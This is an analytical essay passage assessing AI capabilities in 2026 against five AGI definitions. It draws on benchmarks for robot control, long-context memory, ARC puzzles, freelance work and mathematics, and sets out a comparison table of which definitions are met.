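Working out where to move a body is a cognitive task, although moving it mostly falls outside the definition. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

A simulation removes the problems of worn joints and weak motors, so more of the difficulty lies in perceiving and planning. The tasks still require balance and timing, though, so it's hard to say how many of the 39 failures were cognitive. The distinction between cognitive and physical failures doesn't matter for HLMI and FAOL, which include physical work, and an AI that fails two times in five in a simulation is a long way from meeting either.

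### Memory and learning on the job

A new employee who is mediocre in the first week may be good by the third month. A language model normally does not change after training, so anything it learns during a job has to fit into its context window, the text it can take into account at once.

Models now make good use of that window. OpenAI tests this by hiding eight similar items in a long text and asking for a particular one. On the longest texts, Astra scores 96.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 73.8%. When the window fills up, an experimental feature in OpenAI's coding software lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier windows. Hendrycks and colleagues would call this a workaround for missing long-term memory.

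Finding an old fact is also easier for AI than improving with practice. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI improves over repeated attempts, and early results suggested that it struggles to. Those results predate Astra, which learns the ARC games within a single session. But Huxiu observes that Astra loses the notation it invents for each game afterwards, so it can't build on it in the next game.

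### Five definitions applied to the evidence

AI has a jagged profile, with abilities far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. The table applies five definitions to this profile. The scale by Morris and colleagues has two rows because the result depends on the level.

| Definition | Verdict | Main evidence | What a jagged profile does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues' "Emerging AGI": at least equal to an unskilled human on most cognitive tasks | Met | They gave ChatGPT this rating in 2023 | Very little, because the required level is low |
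| Their "Competent AGI": at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Undecidable | Public tests sample few tasks and seldom compare AI with a representative group of adults | The verdict depends on how many gaps "most" allows |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: a well-educated adult's level in all ten abilities | Not met if notes don't count as memory; otherwise undecidable | Their published scores stop at GPT-5 | One weak ability is enough to fail |
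| ARC Prize: able to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently | Undecidable | Better than the median person at ARC-AGI-3, but earlier models learned a board game poorly | One lasting failure is enough, because of the word "any" |
| OpenAI's charter: better than humans at most economically valuable work | Not met | 16.1% of freelance projects in July; much paid work is physical | One weak task can hold up a whole job |
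| Transformative AI: a change comparable to the industrial revolution | Not met so far | No change of that size has happened yet | It may not matter, because one strong ability could be enough |

Performing above the level of the median adult does not increase coverage. In mathematics, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would count the same as a correct answer to a school exercise, so AI can astonish mathematicians without getting any closer to meeting most of these definitions.

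A gap in an AI's abilities reduces the share of jobs it can do more than the share of tasks it can do. Suppose that each of 100 jobs consists of ten tasks, one of which is remembering what the customer wanted months ago. An AI that can do everything except that covers 90% of the tasks but can't do any of the jobs alone. This may partly explain the low score on freelance projects, since one bad component can make the whole delivery useless.

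Investors' expectations are another sign that AI hasn't transformed the economy yet. If people expected explosive growth soon, they would save less and firms would want to borrow more, so interest rates after inflation should rise. Economists make this argument in Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026), which explains why markets barely reacted to Huang's announcement. But interest rates reflect investors' beliefs, which may be wrong.

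Counting all AI systems together, as a patchwork or Drexler's services would allow, raises coverage somewhat, since Claude's proofs and GPT-6.2's robot control then count as abilities of the same "AI". The gain is limited because the leading models are good and bad at much the same things. Three companies' models have nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3, and models from two companies failed in the tests of open-ended research.

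To settle "Competent AGI", one of the undecidable rows, somebody would have to give the same broad set of tasks to current models and to a representative sample of adults, as Burnell and colleagues propose. This would be expensive, but the method is clear. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high scores on tests are not the same as the flexibility people show in the real world. This is a good objection to the tests now in use, but it would be much weaker if the set included long, messy tasks of the kind people do at work.

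### What the results imply for feasibility

AI has now done several things that were beyond it in 2025. Before that year began, one forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* marks the forecast as false. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved less than eleven months after the deadline, with Anthropic's Claude rather than an OpenAI model.

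ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles, has a similar history. At least two ordinary people solved each puzzle, but the best entry in the 2025 competition scored only 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Entrants had a small computing budget, so this comparison exaggerates the gap between people and AI. Still, GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November 2026, which largely ended the puzzles' reputation for being hard for AI.

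The tasks AI does not yet cover are fewer but important: finishing most freelance projects without help, running a small business, inventing a research method that experts would adopt, and improving at a job over months. The judges have not yet ruled on most of the Marcus–Brundage tasks, such as following a film or writing an outstanding book.

A single success proves that a machine can do a task, whereas a failure may reflect only the methods and money available at the time. None of the tests described here has found a cognitive task that people can do and that some argument shows no machine ever could.

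The tasks that AI still does badly mostly take a long time, and their results are hard to judge quickly. Marcus suspects that Astra, like other recent models, will do best where answers can be verified, and the results so far fit that. A computer can check a proof in Lean within hours or days and report to the model which step failed. A shop's owner may not find out for months that approving everybody's leave was a mistake, and it may take years to learn whether a research method is any good. Developers can therefore give a model millions of attempts at tasks that can be checked quickly, but very few at the slower ones. People learn to run shops from a handful of slow and ambiguous results, so learning from so little must be possible, but nobody has yet shown that present training methods can do it.
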